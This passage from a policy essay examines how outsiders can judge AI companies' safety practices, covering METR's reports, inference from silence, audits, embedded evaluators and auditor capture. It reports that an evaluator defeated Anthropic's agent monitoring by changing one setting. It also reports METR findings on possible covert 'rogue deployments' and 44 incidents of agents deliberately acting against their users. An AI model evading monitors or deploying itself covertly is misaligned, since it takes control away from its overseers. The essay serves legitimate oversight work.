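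Outside testers may depend on the company for access and money. The best evidence of this comes from METR, itself an outside tester. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the final report. But METR let any company leave the project silently before approving the release of that company's information. METR also set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It explained that its work relies on good relationships with companies.

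METR deserves credit for admitting this, and it stands by its conclusions. But its report does little to show whether Google or Meta manages its agents better, although METR may know more about that than any other outsider.

Outsiders also can't test models that companies use only internally, and may not know these models exist. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could make one very hard to shut down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Tests of public models would have missed much of this. The most promising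 remedy is to let evaluators work inside the company.

The last obstacle is specific to conglomerates. A company with cloud, retail or phone businesses will have long policies on privacy, fraud, child safety and network security, and may present them all as "responsible AI". These policies, such as Meta's bug bounty rules, can be very good without covering a model that sabotages research or hides its abilities. A reader can avoid most of the confusion by asking which models a policy covers, which severe harm it is meant to prevent, and what the company must do if a test goes badly, which general policies usually don't specify.

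### What silence means

If a company publishes nothing about how it tests for severe dangers, how much an outsider should hold that against it depends mainly on how often a careful company would also publish nothing.

How much an outsider can infer from a company's silence about its safety tests depends on how often companies with good practice publish theirs. Suppose the outsider starts with even odds that the company's practice is good, and that 80% of companies with good practice publish their tests, compared with 30% of those with poor practice. Then 20% of the good companies and 70% of the poor ones are silent, so the chance that a silent company is good is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. If only 40% of the good companies publish, 60% of them are silent, and the chance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, which is barely different from the 50% the outsider started with.

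All the numbers in this table are invented, and every row starts from even odds:

| Situation | Good companies that publish | Poor companies that publish | Chance of good practice after silence | Chance of good practice after publication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Careful companies are usually open** | 80% | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| **Careful companies are often secretive** | 40% | 30% | 46% | 57% |
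| **The company has no frontier model to test** | 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| **The law requires publication** | 99% | 90% | 9% | 52% |

Once transparency laws require nearly every company to publish safety information, readers can learn very little from the fact that a company has published and have to judge the contents. Failing to publish becomes much stronger evidence against a company.

Outside observers can also easily count the same silence several times. Under the first row's assumptions, three independent silences would lower the chance of good practice to about 2%. But if one decision by the legal department explains all three, the chance is still 22%.

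Amazon has published a framework and an evaluation of Nova Premier, but it is silent on narrower questions, such as what limits it puts on using its own models internally. Most companies say little about those limits, so Amazon's silence should hardly change anyone's view of the company.

Participants could leave METR's project silently, so readers can't tell from a company's absence from the report whether it ever took part. Amazon, for example, is not one of the four companies in the report, but The Decoder lists it among those with which METR has run pilots. That pilot may well have been a separate project.

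Apple is closest to the third row. It has no clear AGI aim and plans to build on Google's Gemini, so it may have no frontier model of its own to test. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle AGI. It is more reasonable to ask how Apple tests a Gemini-based assistant on its phones, because Google's reports may not cover Apple's changes.

Alibaba's silence means more because its models are stronger and it says it aims to build artificial superintelligence. It has published no framework and no results on severe dangers, and it did not answer the institute's survey. The missing framework may reflect local custom, since none of the large Chinese companies appears on METR's list of published frameworks, so it belongs nearer the second row. The unanswered survey belongs nearer the first, because Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did answer. Alibaba's researchers also disclosed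 the ROME incident voluntarily, and the institute says the company is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Overall, the evidence justifies a lower opinion of Alibaba's testing, but not the confident verdict that three silences might suggest.

### What an audit would reveal

Independent audits could make safety practice easier to judge. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and compare its practices with outside standards, using information the public can't see. An auditor could read xAI's unpublished risk tiers and see whether xAI had applied them, or check whether Google had good reasons each time it moved an alert threshold. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and its decisions, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a badly run organisation.

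Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, an auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less on trust. At level 4, which like level 3 is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

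The levels would prevent people from misunderstanding what an audit shows. In finance, the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI company could similarly advertise that it had "passed an audit" when the auditor had mostly checked documents the company selected. Audits also go out of date when a company changes a model or its safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

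The proposal fits conglomerates imperfectly because it concentrates on closed models and the companies that develop them. It would mostly leave out Alibaba's open-weight models, Microsoft's sale of OpenAI's models, and much of what Apple does with Gemini.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such assessment. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR said the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed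 it.

In a longer investigation at Anthropic, published in November, METR learned things the public couldn't have known. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October without releasing them. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

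In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased models.

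This access is deep, but it falls short of what most employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

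A detail in Apollo's terms can determine what the public learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer informally told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. That is much better than silence, but readers might never learn about the monitor.

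The large technology companies' public commitments are less specific. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites a post by Demis Hassabis among the calls for such evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA have signed the White House accord, in which companies pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm to review its paperwork for a week. Neither the statements of support nor the accord specifies which evaluators will be let in, what they can see or what they can publish.

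Google and Meta have already shared internal models and private information with METR. A natural next step would be for METR or another evaluator to check that information against the companies' live systems.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for such agreements. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. They would get anything they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, giving Meta's directors the independent source of information they need.

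### Government testers, employees and standard reports

Government testers can give the same tests to several companies' models, so their results should be easier to compare than the companies' own. These testers don't need a company's money, although they may need its permission. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But they doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set standards and punish negligent audits.

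Hassabis has proposed something in between, with companies giving a standards body their models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* says the body would test for cyber, biological and agent-related risks and update its tests every quarter. Thirty days is longer than the two to three weeks Google gave its outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) cites a CNN report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing such a body. However, a test before release comes too late to catch harm from a model that employees have already been using for months.

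Whistleblowers can reveal problems that testers didn't think to look for. They may know that a manager narrowed a test to meet a deadline, or that a worrying result never reached the board. Employees also have to feel safe answering an evaluator's questions.

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious either way. An agreement with an evaluator should therefore specify what staff may say and protect them when they say it.

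Standard reports would reveal less than any of these measures, but they would take little work to produce and would cover every company. A useful report would state which version of the model the company tested, how many runs it did, which tests it dropped since the last report and who accepted the remaining risk. For incidents, it would state how many records the company searched and how many failures it found. Companies could still lie, but giving a false answer to a precise question is riskier for them than leaving something out. Auditors could also check the most important answers.

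### Secrecy, cost and capture

Companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the precautions OpenAI took during a pilot in the summer of 2026. Two evaluators used company devices that never left the building, and someone from the company accompanied them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

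The precautions on site seem reasonable, but hiding the redactions goes further than secrecy requires. An evaluator can say that a passage is missing, and whether it matters, without revealing what it contained. Other industries manage similar risks. European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under such a rule might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

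A company that volunteers for outside scrutiny may also create evidence that could be used against it in court, a risk its rivals can avoid by refusing. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI evaluator's notes. Clear procedures can reduce this risk, but it is a strong argument for requiring audits of every leading company instead of relying on volunteers.

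Evaluations cost little for a conglomerate. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two years of one person's work. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack caused it "great cost and delays", so preventing one such incident could pay for many evaluations.

Skilled evaluators are much scarcer than money. Keeping a team of six at each of the six companies with a clear AGI aim would take 36 people, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. If evaluators can't cover all six companies, they should probably start with those whose internal models are strongest, even though this would leave the least transparent companies for later.

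The most serious objection to relying on outside auditors is auditor capture, in which an auditor becomes too close to the company it checks. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. AI evaluators are often small, so losing one big client could hurt them badly. Some of their staff may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one.

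The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes that evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also proposes that their funding should continue after an unflattering report. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, would probably fail the ownership test as an evaluator of Meta's models. Goodfire is harder to classify. It is independent, and Mowshowitz relays a report that it turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work there, so its role looks more like consulting than auditing.

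A shared fund would address the problem more directly. If all the large developers paid into it and someone else assigned the evaluators, no company could punish a critical report by ending a contract. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect steam boilers after an explosion in 1865. It grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to check the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

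Evaluators' beliefs can bias them, as money can. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. People with those worries may look harder for danger, which is useful in a tester, but they may also interpret ambiguous results too pessimistically. Using several evaluators with different views and publishing their disagreements would help more than looking for people with no opinions.

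Even an independent evaluator with excellent access may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure a result shows much about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. An auditor could establish fairly reliably that Google ran its tests, reported them honestly and followed its framework. But whether passing those tests means that a model is safe is a scientific question that better access to Google would only partly answer.
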